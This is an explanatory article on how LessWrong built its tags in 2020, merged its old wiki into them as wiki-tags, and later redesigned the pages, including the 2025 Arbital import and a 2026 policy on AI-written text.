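# LessWrong's tags and wiki: the 2020 merger and its pages on alignment concepts

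## Why did LessWrong add tags in 2020, and how do they work?

LessWrong is an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, where users write posts and comment and vote on each other's writing. In 2020 the team that runs the site added tags, which are topic labels that users attach to posts, and later that year merged an older, separate wiki into them. The combined pages, called wiki-tags, have editable text about a concept and usually a list of the posts that carry the tag. Many deal with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

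The forum dates from 2009. In 2017, when its future was in doubt, Oliver Habryka put together a new team and relaunched it as LessWrong 2.0 to speed up intellectual progress on important problems. In 2020 the team's members wrote as the LessWrong team. They took the name Lightcone Infrastructure on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment research, shares posts and wiki-tags with LessWrong. For instance, its *Wiki/Tagging* page is identical to LessWrong's, including the date of the last edit.

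Votes on LessWrong add up to a score called karma. Posts, comments and users all have karma, and users with more karma cast stronger votes. In 2020, an ordinary upvote from most longtime users added two points, whereas every upvote on the old site had added one. Users could also cast a strong vote, which added more points.

### The problem of old posts

LessWrong's front page favours recent posts, which suits discussion of current topics but leaves readers few ways to find a good post from five years ago. Ruben Bloom, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Ruby, made the case for addressing this in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020). He argued that breakthroughs build on earlier ones, as Francis Bacon's work on the scientific method built on a tradition that included Aristotle, Grosseteste and Roger Bacon. Such progress, he said, needs a conversation that thinkers can keep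 up over decades, in a medium where they can find each other's work and newcomers can catch up.

Bloom's historical model was the Royal Society, whose members made up more than half of the scientists behind major discoveries in the 150 years after its founding. He granted that causality is hard to prove, and a society that merely admitted the best scientists would show the same pattern. A more telling example came from LessWrong itself. Over 11 years, users had written 81 posts on anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist. Bloom thought some of them were very good, but none dated from the latest four months, so someone interested in anthropics who arrived in July 2020 would have had little reason to suspect that the archive held anything on it.

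The alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote in *PSA* (2020) that people find LessWrong hard to read because its posts assume a lot of earlier material and use special jargon. A tag could explain a term and gather everything on the subject in one place. He added that tagging also helps anyone who wants to promote an idea, because they can tag the posts about it and write the description that later readers will see.

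Users had tried to organise the archive before. In 2015 the user ScottL published a categorised list of the site's topics, which LessWrong estimates takes 49 minutes to read. LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page lists that post, along with one from November 2019 in which Bloom asked to interview users about tagging, search and wikis.

### The launch, March to August 2020

By mid-March 2020, posts about Covid-19 made up half of all new posts, as Bloom recalled in *[Site Meta] Feature Update* (2020), so the team rushed out its unfinished tagging feature early with a single tag, for coronavirus. Raemon, another team member, announced it on 21 March in *Tagging (Click Gear Icon to filter Coronavirus content)* (2020). Readers could hide the coronavirus posts or show only those, and a new home page section displayed the top three posts from the tag's own page. Only administrators could apply the tag,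 but every user could vote on how relevant it was to a post.

On 22 April the team released tags for all kinds of subjects, as an experiment. Anyone could now apply an existing tag, but only moderators could create new ones. In the announcement, Bloom warned volunteers that they might lose their work if the team later deleted a tag. Users began requesting tags at once. One asked for an investing tag and listed the posts that would go under it, and the team created it.

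Habryka opened tag creation to all registered users on 9 July for "at least a few weeks". Users could create any tags they felt the site lacked, and the team would prune, merge and organise them. The open call for taggers followed on 28 July. Its goals were a good tag for every important concept and relevant tags on every post.

For the second goal, the team put a progress bar on the front page that counted posts with 25 or more karma and at least one tag. One user who hovered over the bar saw a total of 4,735 posts. In the *Tagging Open Call* thread, a team member called the threshold "an awkward compromise". Votes were worth less when old posts collected their karma, so a threshold of 25 included good old posts but also many mediocre recent ones. For recent posts alone, the same team member would have preferred about 50. The team considered raising the threshold midway but decided against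 it, partly because they didn't like the idea of moving the target after people had started. Volunteers tagged the last of the posts with the help of a group video call.

Bloom announced on 22 August that the bar was full. By then users had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts, including about three thousand below the threshold. A post counted as done once it had a single tag, even a broad one such as Rationality. Giving every post at least one tag was easy, which was another reason to leave the threshold alone. Although every well-liked post now had a tag, someone looking up a narrow concept could still miss some of the posts about it.

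### How the relevance vote works

Each tag on a post has a relevance score, separate from the post's karma. Applying a tag casts an upvote on that score, and other users can then vote it up or down with the same strength as their ordinary votes. The score is the sum of all these votes, and the tag stays on the post only while the score is above zero. The table shows how four votes affect one tag on one post.

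| What happens | Vote | Relevance score | Tag on the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of vote strength 2 applies the tag | +2 | 2 | Yes |
| A user of strength 3 votes it down | −3 | −1 | No |
| A user of strength 1 tries to apply it again | +1 | 0 | No |
| A user of strength 2 applies it | +2 | 2 | Yes |

In the early design, a user who tried to apply a tag with a negative score got no message if their vote didn't lift the score above zero, so it looked as if the site had failed to record the tag.

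The score also sets the default order of posts on a tag's page. Raemon explained in *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)* (2020) why the team did not just sort by karma. His example was "Meditations on Moloch", a much-admired essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. If it had first appeared on LessWrong, someone might have tagged it "economics" because it touches on economic ideas, and its karma would have put it at the top of the economics page, where it does not belong.

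Raemon was also dissatisfied with the voting system and proposed an alternative. Users would vote to place each post in one of five relevance buckets. The median vote, weighted by karma, would decide the bucket, and posts within each bucket would be sorted by karma. He objected that one person can't order a tag page sensibly when votes are summed. A tagger can give only a small or a strong vote, so a barely relevant post lands next to a central one until other people vote. He expected at least half of all tag pages to attract so few voters that their order would be worse than sorting by karma alone.

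Multicore, one of the most active taggers, had no strong preference but saw a risk in using the median vote. A troll could add a tag to many unrelated posts and rate them all "Top", spoiling even a well-established page, because each of those posts would have only the troll's vote. Under summed votes, a single vote is small compared with a good post's total. The team kept the sums, which it had already built. Raemon had estimated that the alternative would take around a week's work. Multicore shared some of the worry about pages with few votes, and had started the exchange by urging users to vote on relevance, because it takes several people's votes to put a page in decent order.

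### Core tags, filters and new tags

Six core tags cover the site's main subjects: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. Rationality is for thinking better, and Practical is for other ways of improving one's own life, such as sleeping well. World Modeling covers science, history and other subjects people study out of curiosity about how things work. World Optimization is for improving the world at large. In April, when World Optimization still included personal improvement, Bloom called the name "not great" because it did not suggest this.

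Readers can also use the core tags to filter the latest posts on the front page. The April release let them choose how much of a tag to see, from none of its posts to only its posts. By July they could also have the site add or subtract a fixed amount of karma when ranking posts with that tag. Habryka set his filter to add 10 points to Rationality and World Modeling posts and subtract 10 from Community posts. Readers could add other tags to the filter in the same way.

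The team's rule of thumb was that a topic deserves a new tag if it has three good posts by at least two authors. A topic could also be too broad for a tag, though this limit was vaguer. A tag for "reductionistic models", for example, would apply to hundreds of posts and help nobody, because so many LessWrong posts explain things by reducing them to their parts. A user who asked for a "health" tag in April withdrew the request after another user pointed out that a question-and-answer site for sceptics had banned the same tag as too general.

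The LessWrong team had the final say. It reviewed each new tag, deleted or merged duplicates, and could override the relevance votes, for example when it split one tag into two.

### Disputes over the design

Some users wanted tags to form a hierarchy, so that a vote for a narrow tag such as Value Learning would also count as a vote for AI Alignment. One of them went to add the AI Alignment tag to "That Alien Message", a story often recommended for building intuitions about AI risk. The story already had the AI Boxing tag, which covers attempts to keep an AI confined, but it was missing from the AI Alignment page. The user reasoned that if boxing was part of alignment, the second tag should be unnecessary.

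A member of the team answered that the story should have both tags. They expected most relationships between topics to be only "almost hierarchical", so a system that always applied two tags together would get the exceptions wrong. Instead, they said, the descriptions of related tags should link to each other. The user agreed with most of this but expected a minority of tags to be strict subsets of alignment, and thought those might be worth automating. Another user suggested that people could vote the broader tag down where it did not fit.

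The team's objection is good for loosely related topics but weaker for strict subsets, where everything under the narrow tag also belongs under the broad one. Without a hierarchy, a post with a narrow tag appears on the broad tag's page only if someone remembers to add the broad tag too. A link to the AI Boxing page helps readers who follow it, but it doesn't add the story to the AI Alignment list.

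One user proposed requiring at least 10 karma to tag, since people who did not know the community would tag badly, but the team left tagging open to everyone. Raemon noted, while describing his rival voting system, that karma-weighted votes let established users undo the work of "an overzealous newbie". This is also true when votes are summed, since a tag that a newcomer applies with strength 1 comes off as soon as a longtime user votes against it. Somebody has to notice the mistake first, which is easier because the team made tagging activity public.

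Creating tags raised the same question more sharply, because a new tag needs a description. A user who admitted to knowing very little about category theory, a branch of mathematics, created a tag for it. Another user found the description "completely uninformative and dismissive" and wrote a better one, which delighted the first user. Team members in the open-call thread defended the original attempt, arguing that any description is better than none. That approach worked in this case, but it depended on a reader who knew the subject happening to see the description.

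One commenter doubted that a special group of taggers was necessary, since most of the initial work seemed finished and people could add tags whenever they noticed a gap. Someone replied that tagging is harder than it looks, because users left on their own create several tags for one concept, write poor descriptions, and don't go back to old posts when a new tag appears. The respondent had also looked into wikis and found that basically all the working ones depend on a small group of very dedicated editors. The commenter accepted this answer.

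A commenter on Demski's post suggested leaving the tagging to GPT, and the team asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, for new tags. The results included "Robotic Autonomy". A team member thought GPT-3 might do a decent job but was wary of giving it any control over how the site classified alignment concepts.

The team mainly wanted "dedicated ontologists", people who would think about how LessWrong's concepts fit together. A tagger who had been working on obscure topics replied that only someone with the niche interest could tag such posts, and that this was perhaps the main benefit of the system. Raemon, speaking for himself, wanted both kinds of people. Specialists working alone tend to give the same topic different names, so someone has to keep track of the overall structure. Most of the team was also leaning towards making tags more like a wiki, which required people who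 could explain a concept to a stranger. Habryka later defended combining tags with a wiki in a comment on *skunnavakkam's shortform*, a user's thread of brief notes, arguing that the central problem of any wiki is reaching a critical mass and that tagging is much easier than writing.

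## How was the old wiki merged into the tags?

LessWrong already had a wiki when the team built its tags. Users started the wiki in 2009, soon after the forum launched, because newcomers could not follow discussions that assumed years of earlier reading.

### The old wiki

The user badger made the first version of the wiki with TiddlyWiki, a small wiki program that soon proved too limited. Another user, ciphergoth, set up a replacement on Wikia, a company that hosts wikis, and announced it in *Rationalist wiki, redux* (2009). It ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Wikia's usernames applied across all its wikis, and someone on another wiki had already taken badger's, so ciphergoth concluded that LessWrong should host the wiki itself. The site soon did, and the Wikia articles were moved to the new wiki, according to *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* (2009).

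*What isn't the wiki for?* (2009), by ciphergoth, described the wiki as mainly a glossary for newcomers. It said that discussion belonged on the forum, and anything Wikipedia would accept belonged there instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had a similar plan in *Proposal* (2009). Wiki pages would briefly introduce concepts and link to the posts that argued for them at length, and new posts would link to a concept's wiki page instead of an older post. Yudkowsky declined a volunteer's offer to generate a wiki page for every post because he wanted pages only for concepts and didn't want readers to spend their time on the wiki instead of the blog.

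One commenter pointed out an advantage that Yudkowsky had not mentioned. A post can normally link only to earlier writing, but a link to a wiki page can also lead readers to newer posts that someone later adds to that page. On the old wiki, an editor had to add each new post by hand, whereas a tag page lists a post as soon as a user tags it.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought each article should open with a summary of a few sentences and grow over time into a full account, as Wikipedia's articles do. Yudkowsky replied that the short definition was the whole point. The disagreement came up again during the 2020 import.

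Many of the wiki's AI pages came from a paid project. In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed a separate encyclopedia of AI risk that only selected authors could edit. His proposal, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, argued that anyone who wanted a clear picture of the subject had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, then talk to the leading experts for dozens of hours. He roughly estimated the cost at $462,000 over two years, most of it for part-time remote researchers.

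Wei Dai, a regular contributor, suggested improving the existing wiki instead. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) reported that by November the institute had created or greatly expanded a set of AI articles there, and thanked eleven contributors. The institute still meant this as preparation for the larger project. Many of the example titles in Muehlhauser's proposal, such as Seed AI, Value Learning and Nanny AI, also appear among the pages that LessWrong imported in 2020.

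A commenter on the proposal had warned that the internet is "littered with abandoned wikis" and asked what would make anyone spend an hour revising articles after the launch. Muehlhauser agreed that volunteers alone would not do this work. By 2016 the LessWrong wiki had "low traction", according to a page on the AI Alignment Forum, though it still received about two thousand page views a day in September 2020.

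### One kind of page

On 12 September 2020, three weeks after volunteers filled the tagging progress bar, Bloom announced that the team was importing the old wiki into LessWrong. Tags and wiki pages would now be almost the same, except that users could attach tags to posts.

The team expected that old wiki pages would appear in LessWrong's search results and that links to them would show a preview when a reader hovered over them. Readers could also subscribe to the pages and comment on them, and people who arrived from a search engine would find the rest of the forum more easily. The team hoped that the forum's activity would keep the text up to date, though that still depended on someone editing it.

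Bloom went through about 600 old pages and decided what to do with each. The team imported 573 of them, with 266,000 words in total. That is about 460 words per page, so most were closer to Yudkowsky's short introductions than to Nesov's full articles. (The front page of the LessWrong wiki gives a total of 564 articles, probably because MediaWiki leaves some kinds of page out of its count.)

Bloom listed every imported page in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* (2020), sorted by what the team did with it.

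| What the team did | Pages | Examples from AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Made it a new tag | 76 | Recursive Self-Improvement, Seed AI, Ontological Crisis |
| Merged it with an existing tag | 111 | Mesa-Optimization, Instrumental Convergence, Value Learning |
| Made it a wiki-only page | 386 | Friendly Artificial Intelligence, Utility Indifference, Subgoal Stomp |

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve itself. Mesa-optimization happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, possibly with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Utility indifference is a way of designing an AI so that it has no reason to resist people changing its goals or switching it off.

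The list lacks two concepts that matter a great deal in later alignment research. Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained model's own goals match its training objective, and corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The old wiki supplied plenty of text on the AI debates of 2012, but LessWrong's users had to write about these two concepts elsewhere.

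### Why most pages could not be tags

Two thirds of the imported pages became wiki-only. Bloom said a page might be wiki-only because its concept was not notable enough or overlapped heavily with another, or because the page was not about a concept in the usual sense.

He explained only the overlap in detail. If every old page became a tag, a post could have three to five nearly identical tags, and a user looking for the right one would have to choose among them. He preferred one tag for each cluster of related ideas, with links from its page to the others.

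Bloom didn't say which reason applied to which page, but many are easy to guess. The old wiki had pages on both the simulation hypothesis and the simulation argument, and only the hypothesis became a tag. "Agent" became wiki-only, presumably because there was already a tag for Agency. Pages that weren't about concepts included a chat log from April 2009, yearly summaries of the forum's articles, and biographies, such as that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The team wanted to switch the old wiki off eventually, so it kept anything with real content even if it looked odd on the new site.

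Other decisions are harder to understand. Updateless decision theory, a much-discussed account of how an agent should choose, became wiki-only, while a variant of it called ambient decision theory became a tag. A moderator could fix such a mistake by changing one checkbox, which turned a wiki-only page into a tag. Until then, readers could find an explanation of the concept but no list of posts about it.

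### How volunteers merged a page

For the first part of each merge, software copied the old wiki page's revision history into the existing tag's history, ahead of the tag's own edits, and left the tag's current text unchanged. So on the day of the announcement, the old text of all 111 merged pages was on the new site, but readers had to click "History" to find it.

A volunteer then combined the two texts by hand. The edit page linked to the original on the old site and to the last imported revision. The team recommended copying from the imported revision, because the software had already repaired its links. Where the old and new texts conflicted, the volunteer was to keep whichever parts were better.

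The opening paragraph needed particular care because readers saw it in the preview. Volunteers also asked what to do with the old wiki's lists of posts, now that the tag would list posts automatically. They were advised to keep a link only if the post had introduced the term or explained it especially well. Links to closely related pages were to go in a short list near the top, where readers would notice them.

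Bloom first tracked this work in a spreadsheet. On 23 September the team replaced it with a dashboard that listed pages needing work. Its main feature was a set of flags, each for one kind of unfinished job, such as a merge. Any user could set a flag on a page or remove it when the job was done, but administrators decided which flags existed, to keep the number manageable. They planned about five main flags and five to ten minor ones. A volunteer could choose a flag, open the first page on its list, edit it, and click a button to go to the next.

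By then 75 of the 111 merges remained, so volunteers had finished 36 in eleven days. They could discuss a page in a new comment section, which also appeared below the text while they edited. The team had also created a workspace on Slack, a group chat service, where dedicated taggers could talk to each other and the team. When it announced the import, the team opened the workspace to anyone willing to help.

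Bloom declared the import complete on 24 November 2020, after dozens of hours of clean-up that software could not do. The introduction to LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* also calls the import complete, but an appeal for help with the merges remains further down the page, which Multicore last edited in June 2021. The appeal looks like a leftover, because in November 2020 Bloom had already replaced the import flags with permanent ones for page upkeep. The dashboard also gained a feed of new pages, edits and discussions, and a list of the wiki-tags each user had created.

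### Complaints about the import

The announcement left some users unsure where the wiki had gone. One asked whether all its articles were now on the Concepts page, LessWrong's index of tags, and how to create a new wiki page. The team had expected the confusion and admitted the situation was "slightly messy" while it settled the design. Users could create a tag and write its text, but they couldn't create a wiki-only page. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), that changed only in 2025, when the team imported the articles of Arbital, another explanation website.

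The team also planned to redirect the old addresses of imported pages to their new versions and make the remaining pages read-only, so that it would not have to maintain two wikis forever. The company that hosted the old wiki had already tested the redirects successfully. A copy of the old site remains online as a "historical artifact", with a notice directing readers to the new one.

One user noticed that some pages had not been imported, including "Adversarial process", a widely used idea. The narrower "Adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to settle the question, had become a tag. Bloom could see no reason for leaving the broader page out. He had made no entry for it in his spreadsheet, and said he expected to have made some mistakes in judging about 600 pages. He offered to import it, but it is still missing from the list of imported pages. A colleague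 thought the team was unlikely to import most of the other missing pages, some of which were "pretty random and low-quality", but said it would add individual pages if people missed them.

The same user's more serious complaint was that readers of the merged pages saw only the short tag descriptions. The old page on Dark Arts, LessWrong's name for manipulative persuasion, had discussed harmful persuasive technology, and the old Groupthink page had discussed how people think about online communities. The user suggested moving these longer discussions to wiki-only pages, since people just choosing a tag did not need them.

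The reply was that most of the missing text was still waiting to be merged. The Dark Arts page was flagged for merging, though its revision history made it look as if someone had cut the old text on purpose. The team also did not want to split the pages. It thought a tag's page should be a full wiki page, however long, with the site showing only the beginning until a reader clicked "Read More".

This was close to what Nesov had wanted in 2009. It suits readers who want to learn about a concept, because the explanation and the posts are in one place, and the short opening is still enough for a tagger in a hurry. But until volunteers merged a page, the new site showed less of it than the old wiki had. Importing the old text as separate wiki-only pages would have kept it visible from the first day, but it would also have created the duplicates that Bloom was trying to avoid.

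### Choosing a name

The team first called the combined pages "wiki-tags", until someone jokingly called them "twikis" and the name caught on because it was shorter. Users objected that TWiki was already the name of a wiki program and that nobody could guess what the word meant. One user, unsure how to pronounce it, proposed "tagwiki", then noticed that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, already used "tag wiki".

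Bloom was fond of the name "Twiki", but it did worse in a poll, and he accepted that its meaning was less obvious. He announced "wiki-tag" in the same post where he declared the import complete. The edit history of LessWrong's page on the subject shows that he also changed "tagging feature" to "wiki-tag feature" in its description that day.

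## How have the pages been maintained and redesigned since?

Volunteers used the flags on the 2020 dashboard to find pages that needed work. The team judged a page's overall quality with a separate set of grades, which Bloom described in *The LessWrong Tag Grading Scheme* (2021). His examples date from July 2020, so the scheme predates the merger with the old wiki.

### Grades, names and votes on edits

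Every tag started as a Stub and could rise through C-Class and B-Class to A-Class.

| Grade | What the page is like | Bloom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | Has little or no description, or few posts | Alief |
| C-Class | Defines the concept adequately and lists 5–10 decent posts | Conservation of Expected Evidence |
| B-Class | Explains the concept well and lists many high-quality posts | Postmortems & Retrospectives |
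| A-Class | Explains it engagingly, links to related concepts, points out the key posts, and lists almost all relevant posts in a good order | None |
| Flagged | Has a serious problem, such as duplicating another tag | 2020 Election |

Bloom also reserved a Featured grade for a few A-Class tags that could serve as models. An important concept with few posts could still earn a C or even a B. A page could fall back to Stub if users had filled it with posts not clearly related to the concept.

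A-Class was hard to reach because it also required enough relevance votes to put a page's posts in a sensible order. If Raemon was right that at least half of all tag pages would attract too few voters, those pages could not have earned the top grade, however well written they were.

Only tagging moderators could change a grade, though anyone could ask them to. When the scheme began, most tags still had the default grade because the moderators had not reached them, so a reader who saw "Stub" couldn't tell whether the page was poor or had not been assessed.

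A page could also get worse without anyone editing it. Many people apply a tag without reading its description, so its list of posts drifts from the intended meaning. The team's remedy, in the *Tagging FAQ*, was to choose self-explanatory names. For example, it preferred "Emotions" to "Affect" because more people would search for "Emotions". The team also discouraged tags on topics of only temporary interest, and warned that it might reject tags on heated political topics even if LessWrong had posts about them.

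For a time, users could vote on individual edits to a page. The team hoped this would reward good contributions, but admitted in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it "didn't quite work out". Even if it had, readers could not have judged a whole page by these votes, because its quality depends on many edits, including old ones that nobody voted on.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also paired its tags with a wiki. Michael, a user who ran a thread there for proposing tags, noted in 2021 that people were now proposing "entries", which could be tags, articles or both. The EA Wiki's FAQ credits LessWrong with the idea, but the EA Wiki's rules for new topics are stricter than LessWrong's. A new topic must be a central theme of three existing posts by different authors, none of whom is the topic's creator. The forum's staff often reject topics that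 users create to establish a new term.

The two wikis also differ in style. EA Wiki editors write in an encyclopedic tone and add footnotes, which an assistant formats for them. LessWrong encourages a freer tone. One early page creator there found no way to add footnotes, and a team member replied that many people had asked for the feature.

### Filters and automatic tagging

In 2023 the team made the front page's tag filters easier to notice and use, as it explained in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*. A row of buttons offered presets such as "Reduced", which halved a post's karma in the ranking, and "Promoted", which added 25 points to it.

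Promotion therefore helped low-karma posts most. A post with 20 karma ranked as if it had 45, more than double, while a post with 200 ranked as if it had 225. The team would have preferred to multiply karma in both directions but did not think the change was worth the work.

The team also gave Rationality and World Modeling posts 10 extra points by default, except for readers who had already set their own filters. Posts about AI had increased sharply over the previous year. The team considered many of them valuable but didn't want AI to define LessWrong, and it expected solutions to alignment to come from people who had studied broadly. By this time the core tags also included Site Meta, for posts about the site itself.

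A reader who had set a filter to hide AI posts could still see new ones for hours, until somebody tagged them. To fix this, jimrandomh, a team member, built a system that used a language model to tag new posts. Its tags appear in the site's history under the name TagWrong. The system only applied tags that people had already defined, which was a more limited job than the one a team member had hesitated to give GPT-3 in 2020.

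The team wanted to extend TagWrong to more tags but lacked the training data. An old post might lack a tag because someone had decided it did not fit or because nobody had considered it. The 2020 tagging drive had asked for only one tag per post, which left many such gaps.

By July 2024, the default frontpage tab for logged-in users included recommended posts. The recommendation system learned from what people clicked and read, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. The team constrained it to show a wider variety of posts, including older ones, even though this meant people clicked a smaller share of the recommendations. This gave readers a way to find old posts besides looking up a topic.

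### The Arbital import

Arbital was a website that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, wrote many of its articles between about 2015 and 2017. The site also had a large collection on mathematics. The developers built many features but attracted few users, and one developer later recalled that a question-and-answer system was hard to test because nobody asked questions.

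The project ended in 2017, and the site slowly broke down. People could no longer create accounts or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In 2024 its search stopped working too. Habryka, who was already thinking of moving the articles to LessWrong, said its hosting service's restrictions made the search very hard to fix.

On 20 February 2025, RobertM, a LessWrong developer, and three colleagues announced that the team had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public articles and many of its features to LessWrong. Yudkowsky alone had written roughly a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about alignment. That is nearly as much text as LessWrong imported from the entire old wiki in 2020.

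The articles had no set reading order, so the team picked the ones it considered best. Its main list has 19 entries, most of them on AI. One is "Nearest unblocked strategy", about the worry that an AI forbidden to do one harmful thing will find the next best thing that nobody thought to forbid. Another, "Mild optimization", is about an AI that paints one car pink when asked and stops, without going to extremes to perfect the result. A second list has harder pages. The team paid test readers to comment on its choices, and ordered the pages so that someone starting at the top would not miss any major prerequisites. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

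The LessWrong page *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital* is a fuller index. It is based on Arbital's overview of its alignment articles, with some duplicates removed and articles on decision theory added.

Anyone could edit the imported pages, and the team invited people to fill in the unfinished ones. But the team set a "substantially higher bar" for changes to the best pages, especially those written in one author's voice. This protects Yudkowsky's arguments from well-meant edits that would make them less clear. But a page from 2016 may also stay unchanged as the field develops, unless someone writes a separate version.

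The team promised to redirect arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages once Yudkowsky approved, and hoped to do so within a few weeks. It does not appear to have announced that the redirects are working. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, already had a copy of Arbital that loaded faster than the original but lacked many of its features.

### New kinds of page and new features

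Most Arbital articles made poor tags, so the team now let users create wiki-only pages. Bloom explained when to use one in *What's a Wikitag?* (2025). Some subjects are too narrow for a tag, such as a diagram of the probabilities of two events. Other pages are more like posts that the public can edit, and Bloom's example was "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI". Overlap with an existing tag also remained a reason to make a page wiki-only, as with an article on one form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

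When an editor makes a page wiki-only, the site hides the page's list of posts, stops suggesting the page to taggers, and removes its label from posts already tagged with it.

The import also brought lenses, which are alternative versions of a page that appear as tabs beside the main text. According to Arbital's feature guide, lenses explained a concept from different perspectives or for readers with different background knowledge. On Arbital, each page also listed its prerequisite concepts, and readers could mark the ones they understood so that the site could determine which pages they were ready for. LessWrong kept these lists on the imported pages but did not let users add lists to new pages.

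Some users found the word "lens" confusing and suggested "version" or "perspective". They had different uses in mind for a lens, which can be one person's opinionated account of a concept or a rewrite for a particular audience, such as machine learning programmers. A rewrite is easier to combine with a neutral main text because its author doesn't need to disagree with anyone.

Two smaller features help readers with unfamiliar terms in posts. When a reader hovers over a link to a wiki page, the site normally previews the first paragraph, but editors can now write one or more summaries to show instead. This partly settles the old argument between Yudkowsky and Nesov, because a page can have a short definition for the preview and a full account below it. Writers can also link to a page that does not exist yet, and the link appears in red so that readers know nobody has explained the idea and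 editors can see which page is missing.

The edit history now covered lenses and summaries as well as the main text. One user wanted to see which articles a person had worked on, but profiles listed every edit separately, so repeated edits to a single article filled the list. The team agreed that a list of articles was an obvious thing to want, but did not have one.

### Likes and the Concepts page

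Readers could now "like" a page or lens instead of voting on edits. A like counts as much as the user's strong vote, but it is public and does not affect the author's karma. The site uses likes mainly to order the redesigned Concepts page.

The site ranks each page by the highest score among its main text and its lenses. Suppose page A's main text has a score of 30 and one of its lenses has 50, while page B has a score of 40 and no lenses. Page A ranks higher because its top score is 50. Adding a lens can therefore raise a page's position but never lower it.

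The user plex complained that the new Concepts page buried useful tags. Rationality Quotes had 136 tagged posts but took many clicks to find. It had no likes because nobody had written a good article for it. Plex suggested ranking pages by (k+10)(t+10), where k is the like score and t is the number of tagged posts. The table compares Rationality Quotes with two invented pages.

| Page | Likes (k) | Posts (t) | (k+10)(t+10) | Rank by likes | Rank by formula |
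|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality Quotes | 0 | 136 | 10 × 146 = 1,460 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Admired article with no posts | 50 | 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 | 1st | 3rd |
| Moderately liked tag | 30 | 30 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 2nd | 1st |

The added tens keep a page from scoring zero just because it has no likes or no posts. Plex admitted that the formula was opaque and would disrupt alphabetical order.

A team member answered that users could like a page for any reason, including its posts, so anyone who thought Rationality Quotes deserved a higher place could like it. But the team member did not think that having many posts should by itself move a page up. This is reasonable for an index of explanations, since a broad tag can collect hundreds of posts without helping anyone understand a concept. The team member also said that much of the score so far came from themselves and a colleague, Ben Pace, after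 the two had gone through the pages together, so the order at the start mostly reflected two people's judgement.

Plex also found many pages without a category and could not fix them, because only administrators could assign categories. The team member agreed that this needed more thought. Another request was for an easy-to-find feed of recent changes, where editors could follow and encourage each other's work.

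### One text or several?

Habryka had been considering how LessWrong could host more personal reference pages, like those the essayist Gwern revises for years on his own website. In *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis* (2024), written before LessWrong had lenses, Gwern warned that wikis with several versions of each article rarely succeed. People dissatisfied with Wikipedia kept starting such wikis to give every view a hearing, but the sites had too few editors to keep even one version of each page in good order. People soon abandoned their own versions, and the sites ended up deserted. Gwern counted Arbital among the failures. In his experience, the wikis that worked had one agreed text and a small group who did most of the editing.

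Gwern also saw why this model might not suit LessWrong. People write there partly for personal reasons, and anonymous work on a shared text brings little reward. He had stopped editing Wikipedia because other editors kept deleting details he thought interesting. His solution was to keep one shared text at the top of each page and put signed entries below it, which only their authors could edit. If an author's idea came into common use, someone could copy the entry into the shared text.

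Habryka replied that the harder problem was deciding which pages should exist. Video game wikis do well because games already have levels and enemies, and editors can give each one its own page. Thinkers divide up abstract subjects in different ways, and a personal wiki lets each of them choose their own concepts. Gwern answered that a user could write a signed entry even where no shared page existed.

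After the Arbital import, Habryka defended lenses as a way to handle the question of which edits a wiki should accept. He often read Wikipedia articles on subjects he knew well and thought he could write a much better page. But whoever wrote the existing page would probably fight to restore it, wasting his effort. On LessWrong he could write a lens and leave the original alone. The site orders lenses by likes, so a better version can eventually take the original's place.

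Both designs protect a dissenting author's text from removal by other editors. One user in the 2024 discussion had lost text this way after adding personal views on decision theory to a LessWrong wiki page. But Gwern wanted the shared text to stay on top whatever people thought of the entries below, whereas with lenses the most popular version can displace it. Popularity is a reasonable guide when one explanation is clearer than another, but it is less reliable when two versions disagree about what a concept means, because readers may prefer the version they already agree with.

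Gwern's main warning was about the number of editors, which lenses do not directly increase. Habryka acknowledged this in a footnote, saying that a wiki must first solve the problem of getting anyone to care about it. The team does not appear to have published figures on how many lenses users have written since the import. The most useful figure would be the number of pages where a second author has added a lens and readers have come to prefer it. A count of all lenses would be misleading because some came from Arbital with the articles.

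### The 2026 editor and AI-written text

In March 2026 the team released a new text editor and changed its rules on AI writing, as it announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Posts now save to LessWrong's servers as the author types, but wiki-tags still rely on the older backup on the user's own computer. Authors can also let AI agents edit or comment on a draft post by sharing a link to it.

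Under LessWrong's earlier policy, people who used AI for "content for LessWrong" had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the result, and spend at least a minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this rule was a ban, which the team enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

Authors may now include text that an AI wrote or substantially edited if they put it in a labelled block or a collapsible section. They do not need a label for light editing or for research done with AI help. Software checks posts for unlabelled AI text and rejects those that score too high, including posts by established users.

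The team wrote these rules with posts in mind and did not mention wiki pages. The earlier policy was worded broadly enough to include them, but the new announcement leaves it unclear whether an editor must label an AI-written paragraph on a wiki page.

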